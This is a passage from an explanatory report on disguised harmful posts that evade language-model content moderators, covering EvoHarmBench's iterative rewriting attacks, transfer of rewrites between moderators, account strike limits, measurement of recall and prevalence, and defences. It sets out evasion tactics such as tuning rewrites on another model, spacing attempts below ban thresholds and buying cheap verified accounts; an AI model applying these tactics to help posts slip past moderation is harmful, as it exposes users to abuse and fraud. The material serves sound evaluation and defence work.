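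Abuse was the hardest category to disguise, averaging 62.5 per cent compared with about 90 per cent for pornography and for gambling and fraud. This may be because an advertiser can rely on interested customers to work out what is on offer, whereas an insult loses its force if the reader has to puzzle over it. Jian and colleagues don't give a separate starting miss rate for abuse, so it isn't clear how much of the 62.5 per cent is due to rewriting.

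The starting rate of 38.4 per cent comes from posts that users had already disguised and that the researchers chose because a platform's moderation had missed them, so it doesn't describe performance on clean data. The comparison is between one human disguise and a program's repeated improvements on it. The increase of 42 percentage points combines the effects of rewriting the posts at all, having many tries and learning from the moderator's responses. A test with the same number of rewrites, made without seeing those responses, would have helped to separate these effects.

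### Moving the rewrites to another moderator

A poster can avoid most rejections by practising on a different model first. To test this, Jian and colleagues took 1,000 finished rewrites from each of three moderators and submitted them unchanged to the other two.

| Moderator receiving the rewrites | Posts as users wrote them | Rewrites tuned on another moderator | Rewrites tuned on this moderator |
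|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 48.7–52.8% | 73.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 50.3–52.5% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 52.9–55.4% | 73.0% |

The paper reports that the rewrites kept 66 to 73 per cent of their success. This makes the transfer look stronger than it was, because it includes posts that the new moderator might have missed anyway. Measured against each moderator's starting rate, the borrowed rewrites raised misses by 14 to 21 percentage points, while rewrites tuned on that moderator raised them by 36 to 41. Somewhat less than half of the gain carried over. (The borrowed rewrites are samples and the other columns cover all the posts, so the comparison is approximate.)

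Even so, about half of the rewrites passed on the first attempt with a moderator the program had never queried, so a limit on submissions offers little protection against a poster who does the trial and error elsewhere. However, the moderators all used the same policy prompts. A poster practising elsewhere would usually have to guess the platform's prompt, so the rewrites might pass less often.

### How far to trust the 80 per cent

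The program's biggest advantage is that it receives the moderator's written reason for every rewrite, which can reveal the clue the moderator caught. In their layout study, Yang and colleagues assumed a much less informed evader, who sees only whether a post passed and sometimes a score. A platform may tell a user which policy a post broke, but not which phrase led to the decision.

The program also gets many more than twelve verdicts. It scores its starting strategy and then twelve revisions on every post in a group, and a group has about 22 posts on average, so each final strategy is based on about 280 verdicts with reasons. A person with twelve tries at posting one message would have much less to learn from.

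The researchers also measure each strategy's success on the same group of 22 posts that the program used to select it. A strategy can therefore score well by suiting the peculiarities of those posts or through luck in the rewriting. When the researchers ran the process three times on 20 groups with three small models, each model's results stayed within 1.5 percentage points of each other, so the overall success rate is fairly stable. But that doesn't show how well a finished strategy would work on new posts. To find out, the researchers could tune each strategy on half of a group and test it on the other half. The result would matter more for a campaign that hopes to reuse a strategy than for someone who only wants one particular post to pass.

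The test includes no harmless posts, as Jian and colleagues acknowledge, so it can't measure wrongful removals. GPT-5.5 may have done better than GLM 5.1 because it detected more of the disguises, because it removed posts more readily in general, or both.

All five policy prompts told the moderators to pass a post when the evidence was insufficient. The researchers argue that this leniency can't explain the increase, since the prompts were the same before and after rewriting. But rewriting makes the evidence less clear, so the instruction probably applies to more of the rewrites than the originals. A stricter prompt might have produced a smaller increase, along with more wrongful removals.

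#### Could people still read the rewrites?

The comparison model rates each rewrite alongside the original, which ordinary readers don't see. In Fillies and colleagues' study, GPT-4o-mini usually failed to restore code words without the original, so unaided readers may understand fewer of these rewrites than the ratings suggest. Some of the intended readers would know the code, though, especially in gambling or pornography.

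Jian and colleagues checked the automatic ratings against human judgments of whether a rewrite still conveyed the original harmful intent. They sampled 520 rewrites, aiming for equal numbers above and below the 0.5 threshold, and kept the 438 that had passed the moderator.

| Automatic readability score | People found it harmful | People found it harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or higher | 228 | 44 | 272 |
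| Below 0.5 | 128 | 38 | 166 |

(There should be no more than 260 rewrites in the upper row according to the sampling method, so the paper contains an error somewhere.)

The automatic score agreed with people in 266 of the 438 cases, or 60.7 per cent. Labelling every rewrite harmful would have matched their judgments in 81.3 per cent of cases. In most of the disagreements, the automatic score underrated the harm, so the researchers conclude that their success rates are conservative.

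That conclusion depends on the mix of high and low scores, which was very different in the main results. People found 84 per cent of the high-scoring rewrites harmful and 77 per cent of the low-scoring ones. In the main test, an average of 80.3 per cent of rewrites passed with a high score, and the other 19.7 per cent either failed to pass or passed with a low score. If 84 per cent of the first group were harmful, then 67 per cent of all rewrites were harmful and passed with a high score. Even if the whole second group had passed and 77 per cent of it had been harmful, the share of all rewrites that passed and were harmful would be only about 83 per cent.

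The true average for the seven large models is therefore probably between 67 and 83 per cent, if the sample represents them well. It could easily be lower than the published 80.3 per cent. Even 67 per cent is far above the starting rate of 38.4 per cent, so errors in the readability score can't account for most of the increase.

The rates also depend on which model does the rewriting. The other two rewriting models that Jian and colleagues tried against Gemini were much less successful.

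### How many attempts does a poster get?

The query budget is the number of submissions an evader can make before being stopped or giving up. In Shen and colleagues' tests, TextFooler needed hundreds of queries per post, which is more than one person with one account could submit.

Facebook's penalties are one example of what an ordinary user can expect. According to Meta's *Restricting accounts*, last updated in November 2024, a first strike usually brings only a warning. Two to six strikes can lead to limits on particular features, such as posting in groups. The seventh strike blocks the user from posting or commenting for one day, the eighth for three days, the ninth for seven, and each later one for 30.

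If every rejected post led to a strike, a user could make seven attempts before the first posting block. If each attempt had an independent 10 per cent chance of getting through, at least one of the seven would succeed about half the time. A user rejected eleven times would spend a total of 71 days blocked before a twelfth attempt. If 100 of EvoHarmBench's 280 verdicts were rejections, the blocks would total more than seven years.

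Meta's *Disabling accounts*, updated in July 2025, says Meta may also disable an account after five strikes, which doesn't quite match the longer schedule of penalties. A single post can be enough if the violation is severe. Someone disguising child sexual exploitation material may therefore get only one rejected attempt before losing the account, while someone disguising a mild insult may get ten or more.

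Enforcement can be looser in practice. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) concerns an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers. Meta had restricted the account ten times, seven times for 30 days, before banning it for threats against a journalist. The restrictions blocked live broadcasts but not posts, because posting suspensions apply only to Facebook. Even when Meta banned the account, it hadn't reached the threshold for an automatic ban. Strikes expire after a year, and not every violation earns one, so a patient poster can stay below the threshold by spreading attempts out.

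A banned poster may also try again from a new account. Meta says it disables accounts people create to get around its restrictions, but it has to find them first. The University of Cambridge tracks what sellers charge for text-message verifications that let customers register fake accounts. The Star's *How much does an army of bots cost?* (2025) gives average prices of $0.08 for Facebook, $0.10 for X and Instagram, and $0.11 for TikTok. Verifying 100 Facebook accounts would therefore cost about $8. The buyer still has to run the accounts and keep them from being linked, but a campaign could plausibly afford hundreds of attempts. Prices are much higher in Japan and Australia, where SIM cards cost more and buyers have to show photo identification.

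Many people never use the retries available to them. In a statement quoted by Silicon Republic, Meta said that most people respond well to a warning and an explanation, while some are determined to break the rules regardless. A test that treats every rejected user as an adaptive evader would therefore overstate a platform's overall miss rate, even if its results were accurate for the determined minority.

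#### Delayed and silent decisions

EvoHarmBench returns each verdict immediately. A platform that reviews posts after publication may take hours or days, so a post that is still up may just be waiting for review, and the evader can't tell how long to wait before counting it as a success.

Silent restrictions are more confusing to the evader. Suppose the moderator catches 90 of 100 disguised posts. The platform removes 45 of those openly and leaves the other 45 visible only to their authors. The evader sees 55 posts that seem to have worked, but only 10 of them, or 18 per cent, have reached anyone. A program that learned from these results would keep many disguises that had failed.

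Posters can get round this by checking from a second account or watching for replies. Replies also show whether readers understood the post, which EvoHarmBench has to estimate with a model. Yang and colleagues allow for this kind of feedback in their account of what an evader can learn.

Withholding information also affects people who aren't trying to evade anything. Many of the more than 750 public comments in the Oversight Board's case came from users who said they didn't understand why Meta had disabled their accounts, and some said they had received no explanation. The Board wants platforms to give detailed reasons for account bans, which would help these users, though evaders could learn from them too.

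### What an adaptive test should report

A single success rate after twelve rounds isn't enough to compare moderators, because a platform may stop most posters much earlier. A test should give the rate after one attempt, after a handful and after many. The number of attempts should include every submission the program learned from, even those of other posts or from other accounts.

Evaluations should report the number of rejected submissions as well as the total, as Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) recommend in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, because a rejection can get an account banned while an accepted post carries almost no risk. A program that gets five rejections in 50 submissions is therefore a much greater threat than one that gets 45.

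The kind of feedback matters as much as the amount. Running the same program with written reasons, with bare verdicts, and with delayed or misleading verdicts would show how much of its success depends on information that posters don't have. Comparing those runs with the same number of blind retries would show how much each kind of feedback helps.

Researchers should test the final strategies on posts that the program has never used, and include harmless posts in the same disguises. The harmless posts would show whether a moderator catches more evasion only because it also removes more wordplay and algospeak. People who haven't read the originals, preferably including members of the poster's intended audience, should judge whether the rewrites are understandable.

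Adaptive tests are harder to compare than static ones because each moderator faces different posts. Publishing results for a shared set of borrowed rewrites, as Jian and colleagues did for three of their models, makes comparison easier. But once developers can train on such a set, it has the same weakness as any other static test. Researchers now use DynaHate, for example, as a fixed dataset.

Outside researchers can simulate account penalties and delays, but only a platform can test its whole system with them in place. Platforms also have records of how many people gave up after a rejection, how many tried again and how many versions they needed. Those figures would give a much better estimate of how many attempts a poster can realistically make than Facebook's strike rules do, but platforms don't seem to publish them.

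## Why do clean test sets overstate accuracy on a live platform?

Nobody has disguised the posts in a clean test set to fool the moderator, but a live platform receives a mixture of plain and disguised violations. If *e* is the share of violations that are evasive, then

field recall = (1 − e) × recall on clean posts + e × recall on evasive posts

where field recall is the share of all violations on the platform that the moderator catches. Suppose it catches 95 per cent of plain violations and 27 per cent of disguised ones. (The second figure is plausible for persistent evaders, since 73 per cent of EvoHarmBench's rewritten posts got past GPT-5.5 with their meaning intact.) If one violation in ten is evasive, field recall is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.27, or 88 per cent. If four in ten are, it is 68 per cent. A clean test gives 95 per cent in both cases.

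The evasive share can also grow as the moderator improves, because better detection of plain posts gives posters more reason to disguise them. Suppose an update raises recall on clean posts from 90 to 95 per cent, but the evasive share then rises from 10 to 20 per cent. Field recall falls from 84 to 81 per cent even though the test score rises.

### How many violations are disguised?

No platform seems to publish an estimate of *e*, and independent platform-wide estimates are also hard to find. The closest figure comes from *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026), a study of fans of otome games, which are romance video games aimed mainly at women. On Weibo, a Chinese social network, nearly 40 per cent of the toxic passages in these fans' posts used slang, emoji or some other variation on plain wording.

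That doesn't mean *e* is 40 per cent, even in this community. The study counted passages, and one post can contain several. Community slang and memes made up 26 per cent of the toxic passages, and some of that is probably just how fans talk to each other. If the sample came from posts that were still online, it would also contain too many disguised ones, because Weibo would already have removed more of the plain ones.

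Posts with disguised toxicity drew an average of 26.8 comments, compared with 8.4 for openly toxic posts. A platform that cares about how many people encounter abuse might therefore weight *e* by attention. If 10 per cent of violations were disguised and each drew 3.2 times as much attention as an open one, they would receive 26 per cent of all attention to violations. The difference in comments may be partly due to moderation, though, if Weibo limited the reach of openly toxic posts.

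*An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) documents evasion on a children's gaming platform that masks banned text with hash marks. The researchers used the masked messages to select users, then read those users' full chat histories and sorted their evasion techniques into types. This method works well for identifying which disguises exist, but selecting users this way means it can't measure how common disguise is.

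A direct estimate would need a random sample of posts, labelled by people who know the slang. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) came close. It uses a random sample of 20,000 tweets for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries, all posted on 21 September 2022 and collected ten minutes after posting, before Twitter had time to remove many of them. Three annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral and recorded whom the hateful ones attacked, but they did not record whether the wording was disguised.

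Hateful tweets averaged 0.7 per cent of the samples, or about 140 in 20,000. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues later put the share at 0.29 per cent, using more tweets. If 14 of the 140 were disguised, the 95 per cent confidence interval for *e* would run from about 6 to 16 per cent. With the recalls used above, field recall could be between 84 and 91 per cent. Annotators would also label some coded insults as neutral, so the estimate of *e* would probably be too low.

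### Misses that nobody reports

If the moderator catches 95 per cent of undisguised violations and 27 per cent of disguised ones, it will catch 755 out of 1,000 violations when about 29 per cent of them are disguised.

| Violations | Caught | Missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 677 | 36 | 713 |
| Disguised | 78 | 209 | 287 |
| All | 755 | 245 | 1,000 |

The platform has a record of the 755 violating posts it removed. It learns of a miss only if someone reports the post or staff find it in a sample they review. If users report 40 of the 245 misses and the platform confirms them all, it knows of 795 violations. Measured recall is then 755 / 795, or 95 per cent, although true recall is 755 / 1,000, or 75.5 per cent.

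The proactive rate in Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* has the same weakness. It is the share of violating content the company acted on that it found before anyone reported it. In the example, that is also 755 out of 795. The 205 violations that nobody reported don't affect the figure.

Reported misses are still useful if a platform treats the result as an upper limit. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper from Meta, derive the limit as

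recall ≤ T / (T + (1 − δ)C)

where T is the number of correct removals, C is the number of posts the platform removed only after a confirmed report, and δ is the largest plausible share of those reports that didn't reveal a genuine miss. With T = 755, C = 40 and δ = 0, recall can't exceed 95 per cent, but it could be much lower.

The limit can prove that a platform missed its recall target, but not that it met one. In one of the paper's examples, a platform makes a million removals and confirms 140,000 misses. Even if every removal was correct, recall is at most 87.7 per cent, so the platform missed a target of 95 per cent, however few users send reports. The limit is not valid if T leaves out violations that another part of the platform removed, because recall would then look lower than it was.

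User reports probably reveal fewer disguised misses than plain ones, since many disguised posts are meant for sympathetic readers. If users reported all 36 plain misses in the table but only four disguised ones, someone studying those 40 reports would conclude that disguise was involved in 10 per cent of misses, when the true share was 85 per cent.

The platform also has to recognise the violation once someone reports it. Agarwal and colleagues warn that the automated system, the second review and the audit can share a mistaken reading of a policy. If a reader reports "teapot" as an insult and a model similar to the original moderator reviews the complaint, that model may dismiss the report, and the platform then never counts the miss.

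#### Test sets made of misses

A test set built from posts that escaped moderation understates accuracy. If the platform tested its moderator on the 245 misses above, the moderator would presumably miss all of them again, though it misses only 24.5 per cent of violations overall.

A different moderator would do better on these posts but would still appear less accurate than it is. Suppose it also catches 95 per cent of plain violations and 27 per cent of disguised ones, and its mistakes are otherwise unrelated to the first moderator's. It would miss 63 per cent of the 245 posts, because 209 of them are disguised. EvoHarmBench's starting miss rate probably has this bias, since all its original posts had escaped moderation.

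This also affects estimates of *e*. In the example, disguised posts make up 10 per cent of the violations the moderator caught, 85 per cent of those it missed and 29 per cent of the total. A platform that looked only at its removals would think evasion was about a third as common as it is.

### When violations are rare

Violations make up a far higher share of posts in many test sets than on a live platform. This raises precision, the share of flagged posts that break the rules, even when the moderator's recall and false positive rate stay the same. The table compares a balanced test set with a random sample in which 0.7 per cent of posts are hateful, using a recall of 90 per cent and a false positive rate of 5 per cent for both.

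| | Balanced test set | Random posts |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Violations | 500 | 700 |
| Violations caught | 450 | 630 |
| Acceptable posts flagged | 25 | 4,965 |
| Precision | 95% | 11% |

To reach 90 per cent precision on the random posts with the same recall, the moderator could flag only 70 of the 99,300 acceptable ones, a false positive rate of 0.07 per cent. A platform would normally get closer to that rate by requiring a higher score before removing a post, which lowers recall. Disguised violations tend to score lower than plain ones, so many of them would be among the first missed. Telling a language model to allow unclear posts could have a similar effect.

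Tonneau and colleagues used average precision to compare performance on test sets and random tweets. To calculate it, they ranked posts from the highest to the lowest score and averaged the precision at successive levels of recall. Across all models, languages and countries, average precision was 87.2 per cent on HateCheck, 40 per cent on other academic datasets and 9.4 per cent on random tweets. The table gives some of the individual results.

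| Model and language | HateCheck | Academic datasets | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, English | 88.5% | 38.8% | 4.6% |
| Perspective, English | 95.1% | 58.9% | 10.1% |
| Perspective, Arabic | 89.6% | 18.7% | 10.2% |
| Perspective, Spanish | 96.0% | 50.9% | 34.1% |
| Perspective, French | 96.9% | 40.1% | 37.7% |

Much of the drop occurs because hateful posts are rare on a live platform. A model that ranked posts at random would have an average precision roughly equal to the share of hateful posts in the data. *NaijaHate* (2024), a study of Nigerian Twitter, reports that this share is 31 per cent in English hate speech datasets. In HateDay's random English tweets, it is about 0.4 per cent. Llama's 4.6 per cent on those tweets is therefore over ten times better than chance, while its 38.8 per cent on academic datasets is only slightly better than chance. The lower score doesn't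 show that the model was worse at recognising hate in ordinary tweets.

HateDay shows that a platform couldn't have relied on the models it tested to remove posts automatically. Even the best model for each language or country never had both precision and recall above 50 per cent. Many of the false alarms were rude tweets that attacked no particular group, or tweets that quoted hate speech. But the two language models tested were small ones from 2024, so HateDay can't show how well a large model from 2026 would do. Platforms also have private models and data that may work better.

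### How researchers find their test posts

Hate speech is rare, so finding enough of it by labelling random posts is expensive. Researchers often search for posts containing known hate words and label only those, a method that *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) criticises for giving up representative coverage to save money. The search misses the same posts a keyword filter would. A disguised spelling like "Sn4rvel" or a code word like "teapot" enters the dataset only if someone already knew to search for it or the post also contains a listed word. Such a test set therefore contains almost no evasive posts, however common they are on the platform.

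Word lists and researchers' interests also affect which targets a dataset covers. In HateDay, political hate made up the largest share of all hate speech in the German sample, at 66 per cent, but academic datasets contained much less political hate in two-thirds of the languages and countries. The best models missed political hate disproportionately often in ten of the twelve samples.

Tonneau and colleagues found that models did better where the targets of hate in academic datasets resembled those on Twitter (a correlation of 0.76), while the amount of labelled data made no significant difference. With only twelve samples, other explanations are possible. Models did best on Indian tweets, where the datasets matched the real targets fairly well, but hate was also more common there, at 1.7 per cent, which alone raises average precision.

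Public test posts can also end up in a model's training data, which may have raised newer models' scores on HateCheck. A private test set protects less than it seems to if developers keep adjusting the moderator until it scores well on it. Agarwal and colleagues note that this kind of leakage can make an audit overstate quality in the same way as a shared blind spot. Outsiders can rarely measure the effect because companies publish little about their training data.

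Even a representative test set goes out of date. HateDay covers one day in 2022, before many current code words existed. The otome study found about 320 toxic terms in Chinese and 85 in English that were missing from standard word lists, and it recommends searching for new ones every week. In Cui and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-7B handled ordinary sentences well but had trouble with new terms, so an old test set would not have revealed the problem.

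### Accuracy figures under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation. The reporting template that took effect in July 2025 includes accuracy, precision and recall. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the first reports based on this template, which cover the second half of 2025.

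YouTube reported 99 per cent accuracy but only 0.15 per cent recall for content posted by users. Both figures are possible if violations are rare, because a system that passes nearly everything is then nearly always right. But the low recall looks strange beside the 99.96 per cent YouTube reported for advertisements and the 94 per cent TikTok reported for its whole service.

The three figures can be used to work out what share of the assessed posts broke the rules. Let *s* be that share, and let A, P and R be accuracy, precision and recall. Misses make up s(1 − R) of all posts, and false alarms make up sR(1 − P)/P. Together they must equal the overall error rate, 1 − A, so

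s = (1 − A) / (1 − R + R(1 − P)/P)

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Violating share of assessed posts (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | About 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Under 2% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | About 1% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 3–11% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | About 59% |
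| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | 63–86% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | About 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible |

(The ranges and limits allow for rounding in the published figures, and assume that Meta rounded its accuracy to two decimal places.)

It is hardly credible that 75 per cent of posts on X or 96 per cent of videos on TikTok break the rules. If the three figures describe the same posts, these platforms must have calculated them on a selected set, perhaps posts that their systems had already flagged. Recall on flagged posts leaves out every violation the software missed. Facebook's 52 per cent looks much worse than TikTok's 94 per cent, but Facebook may have used a more representative set of posts. Snapchat's figures can't all describe one set of posts, since its precision and recall would require accuracy of at least 89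 per cent. They may be averages of separate results for different countries.

The rules leave room for such differences. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the template requires platforms to explain their methods but doesn't specify what they should calculate accuracy from. A platform could use the share of its decisions that users failed to overturn on appeal. But a poster whose disguised insult stays up has no reason to appeal, so this measure would leave out successful evasion. The template also calls for recall "for automatically removed content", but nobody can calculate recall from removals alone.

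More recent reports don't fill the gap. According to Social Media Today (2026), TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1 per cent of them without human review. Social Media Today also quotes the company as saying that 97.6 per cent of automated decisions in the previous six months were "confirmed as correct". This is the precision figure in the table, which doesn't account for anything the system missed.

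The EU also runs a public database in which platforms must record each moderation decision. Trujillo and colleagues collected 630 million entries for the second half of 2025. Posts that moderation missed have no entry, and the entries for removed posts don't include the post, so outsiders can't check how many were disguised.

### Prevalence estimates

Prevalence figures come closer to measuring evasion because they don't depend on the moderator or a user noticing a post. Meta estimates prevalence by sampling views of content on its apps and having that content labelled. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) for the first half of the year puts the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook at 0.07 to 0.08 per cent in the second quarter, down from 0.10 to 0.11 per cent at the end of 2025. Meta attributes the fall to its use of language models to close gaps in enforcement.

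The report also puts enforcement precision at about 91 per cent on Facebook and 92 per cent on Instagram. It doesn't give recall, and prevalence can't replace it, because prevalence can fall either when the moderator catches a larger share of violations or when people post fewer of them.

Measured prevalence includes a disguised post only if the labeller recognises it as a violation. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 sampled views are of violating posts, four of them disguised. If the labeller misses three of those four, measured prevalence is 0.07 per cent instead of 0.10. Changes in labelling can therefore affect the figure. In a 2025 report quoted by The Post Millennial, Meta said that prevalence had risen in several categories largely because it had improved reviewer training and workflows.

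Meta says in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it is now using AI to help measure prevalence and that later reports will reflect this. If the same model, or a similar one, both moderates posts and labels the sample used to measure prevalence, a disguise that fools the moderator will often lead to a wrong label in the sample too. Posters could then make prevalence appear to fall by switching to a new code word.

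*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system in which machine learning helps choose which posts to sample and a language model labels them. Choosing posts this way saves money because a purely random sample contains so few violations. This kind of sampling weights each post by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a disguised post that looks harmless and has a 1 in 100,000 chance would count as 100,000 posts if selected. The estimate stays correct on average, but a few such posts can change it a great deal.

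The paper also examines how labelling errors would affect its estimates. To correct for them, a platform needs to know how often the labeller misses a violation, which it can measure by comparing the labels with a trusted set. But if that set contains only undisguised violations, it will overstate the labeller's recall, just as a clean test set overstates the moderator's.

None of these reports separates disguised violations from plain ones, but a platform that measures both prevalence and precision already has most of the data it would need to do so. It samples live posts to measure prevalence and removed posts to measure precision. If people familiar with current slang marked the disguised violations in both samples, the platform could scale up the results to fill in every cell of the table of caught and missed violations. It could then estimate *e* and calculate separate recalls for plain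 and disguised violations.

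## What makes a moderator harder to evade, and at what cost?

Training a moderator on disguised posts has produced some of the largest measured gains, but mostly against disguises like those in the training data. Cleaning up the text, decoding it and looking up slang each help against a narrower range of tricks. Limits on accounts could work against any disguise, though outsiders can rarely measure how well. Most of these defences can also make a moderator remove more harmless posts that look like disguised ones.

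### Normalising characters and spelling

Normalisation converts unusual characters to ordinary ones before any other check, so the keyword filter, the classifier and the language model all receive the cleaned text. Unicode, the standard that gives each character a number, includes a conversion that turns circled letters into plain ones. It doesn't change the Cyrillic "а", because that is a separate letter, so the platform also needs a table of look-alikes. Applying the table to every post would garble ordinary Russian. A safer rule applies it only to words that mix alphabets, but this misses words made entirely of look-alikes.

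This step takes little compute. In tests by Le and colleagues, it stopped most attacks that added accents, but not the spellings that people invent themselves.

Spelling correction can also hide an insult. "Snarvel" isn't in any dictionary, so a corrector might change "snarvell" to "marvel". A platform can avoid this by checking both the original and the corrected version, but the second check adds work and another chance of a false alarm.

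Normalisation does nothing about code words or paraphrases, and it only partly deals with layout. Yang and colleagues considered a platform that strips colour and other formatting from posts. A poster there can still scatter harmful words through a glowing review and mark them with capital letters, which survive in plain text. About 80 per cent of people recognised the hidden content in one layout of this kind. Converting the moderator's copy of the post to lower case wouldn't help, because readers would still see the capitals.

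### Restoring the plain meaning first

A platform can have a language model rewrite each post in plain words, then give the moderator both versions. This could help the moderator catch misspellings, sound-alike words and code words, but only as far as the model can decode them. GPT-4.1 had trouble with disguised Korean, and GPT-4o-mini had trouble with English code words.

Lee and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-7B's score for restoring disguised Korean sentences from 15 to 36 out of 100 by training it on KOTOX. But they tested restoration on neutral sentences and didn't pass the restored text to a moderator, so the scores don't show how many more violations this step would catch.

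The restoring model also has to leave the insult in. Lee and colleagues tested four models on a related task, decoding a toxic sentence and rewriting it without the toxicity. With five worked examples in the prompt, all four got closer to the reference wording than they did with none, but their output also scored slightly higher for toxicity on Perspective. The models had often recovered the words and kept the abuse, which failed the assigned task but is what a moderator needs. Softening "snarvels" to "northerners" would remove the evidence.

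Posters can respond with disguises that already make sense as ordinary text. The Chinese comment about a building sheltered from the wind contains nothing that would prompt a model to look for a second meaning. A model instructed to expect disguises may make the opposite mistake and turn a complaint about teapots at the market into an insult. The restoring model also reads the post, so an embedded instruction can target that model as well as the moderator.

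### Looking up current slang

Retrieval means searching an outside source and adding the results to the prompt. For slang, the software checks each post against a list of current terms and supplies the definitions of any that match. This helps with coded terms that appeared after the model's training data ended. In the study by Cui and colleagues, web search helped Qwen2.5-7B with such terms to some extent.

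The platform has to decide how much of the list to give the model. *From Utterances to Networks* (2026), a study of how slang spreads on Reddit, compared prompts containing one candidate term and its definition with prompts containing the entire glossary for a discussion group. Models given the entire glossary often produced extra output, and the researchers added a separate cleaning step to reduce false positives. Supplying only the relevant definitions keeps the prompt short, but the software must first find the term in the post, and a poster can defeat that search by misspelling the term.

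A prompt can also describe how codes work instead of listing them. Firoozfar and colleagues compared such descriptions with four earlier ways of classifying coded language and with no classification. They conclude that describing the methods behind codes consistently helps a model detect new ones. This is plausible because new codes usually rely on existing methods.

Catching more coded language can mean flagging more plain language. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) tested several models on Chinese online reviews after giving them a definition of coded language and some examples. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught the most coded reviews, but the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B had the highest precision. A glossary entry for "teapot" could similarly lead a moderator to flag ordinary posts by people who sell kitchenware.

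### Showing the moderator a picture

Many recent models accept images, so a platform can render a post as it appears on a phone and give the model the picture along with the text. This is the most direct defense against stacked letters, highlighting and ASCII art. The platform has to choose a screen width, because a column of letters that lines up on one phone may not line up on another.

There is little evidence that this works. In 2024, Berezin and colleagues found that screenshots didn't help with ASCII art, though newer models may do better. Alibaba's *Yuvion VL* (2026) describes a model trained on pictures that people have altered to escape moderation, for instance by adding tiny text or watermarks or by partly covering symbols. Its developers report that it scores an average of 9.9 points higher on safety tasks than open models of similar size. That average covers many tasks, so it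 is weak evidence of how well the model handles text posts with a message hidden in the layout.

Yang and colleagues doubt that a better prompt would solve the problem, because they consider prompt-based fixes too sensitive to wording and unlikely to work on new layouts. They argue that developers need to build knowledge of these transformations into the model, but they don't test such a model. A simpler measure would be to extract the highlighted or capitalised words and submit them to the moderator as a separate text, though a poster could respond by highlighting some harmless words as well.

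### Training on altered posts

Training on KOTOX restored most of the performance that the multilingual classifier XLM-R had lost on disguised Korean. When Lee and colleagues trained it on both disguised and ordinary sentences, it scored 88 out of 100 on the disguised ones and 96 on the ordinary ones, so it improved on disguised text without getting worse on ordinary text.

Even after training, HateBERT, the weakest of the three classifiers, misjudged 36 per cent of sentences with added symbols or emoji and 35 per cent of those with rearranged syllables or spacing, compared with 27 per cent of those with changed sounds. Each sentence combined several disguises, so these figures don't isolate the effect of any one. But they suggest that combining training with normalisation would help, since a simple rule can strip out decorative symbols that still confuse a trained classifier.

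KOTOX also includes disguised neutral sentences, so the classifiers couldn't simply learn that odd spelling means abuse. Training without such sentences can increase false positives. GPT-4o-mini, for example, flagged far more ordinary harmless sentences after it was trained on ten disguised Chinese examples.

#### Ordinary examples don't teach evasion

More of the usual training data seems to help very little. Jian and colleagues trained three small models on 5,000 expert-labelled posts from a commercial platform, half of them harmful. They then ran EvoHarmBench's twelve rounds of rewriting against each model.

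| Model | Attack success rate before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 92.2% | 89.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.2% | 91.4% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 90.6% | 92.5% |

Qwen3-4B's small improvement came mostly from pornography, where the attack success rate fell from 98.6 to 79.0 per cent. The rate rose slightly for advertising, spam and gambling. The training format may be part of the problem, because it taught the models to answer only "yes" or "no", while the test asked for a reason and a verdict.

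These results don't contradict KOTOX's. Jian and colleagues trained their models on ordinary moderation data, without the program's rewrites, and the program then adapted to each trained model. Lee and colleagues trained on disguised sentences and tested on a fixed set produced by the same rules. A poster facing a KOTOX-trained classifier could look for a disguise that those rules don't cover.

#### A model built to resist evasion

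*Yuvion LLM* (2026), by the same Alibaba team as EvoHarmBench, describes a language model whose developers treated evasion as the main problem from the start. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3 models further on safety knowledge, then on labelled posts, some of them disguised. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, which rewards models for good answers, to improve their judgment of ambiguous and disguised posts.

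The developers tested the moderator with a program that rewrites harmful posts to get them past it. The score is the share of rewrites that pass, multiplied by how well they keep their original meaning, so a lower score means the moderator is harder to evade.

| Type of post | Qwen3-32B (starting model) | Yuvion-32B | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising outside contacts | 15.5 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
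| Pornography | 35.3 | 16.8 | 29.6 |
| Abuse | 17.5 | 16.7 | 10.7 |
| Spam | 29.3 | 29.1 | 24.5 |
| Gambling and fraud | 40.9 | 33.7 | 38.5 |
| Overall | 27.7 | 20.6 | 22.3 |

Yuvion-32B beat the much more general GPT-5.4 by a small margin overall, and its training more than halved the scores for advertising and pornography. On abuse, the training made almost no difference, and GPT-5.4 did clearly better. (EvoHarmBench counts each rewrite as a success or a failure, so its much higher percentages aren't comparable with these scores.)

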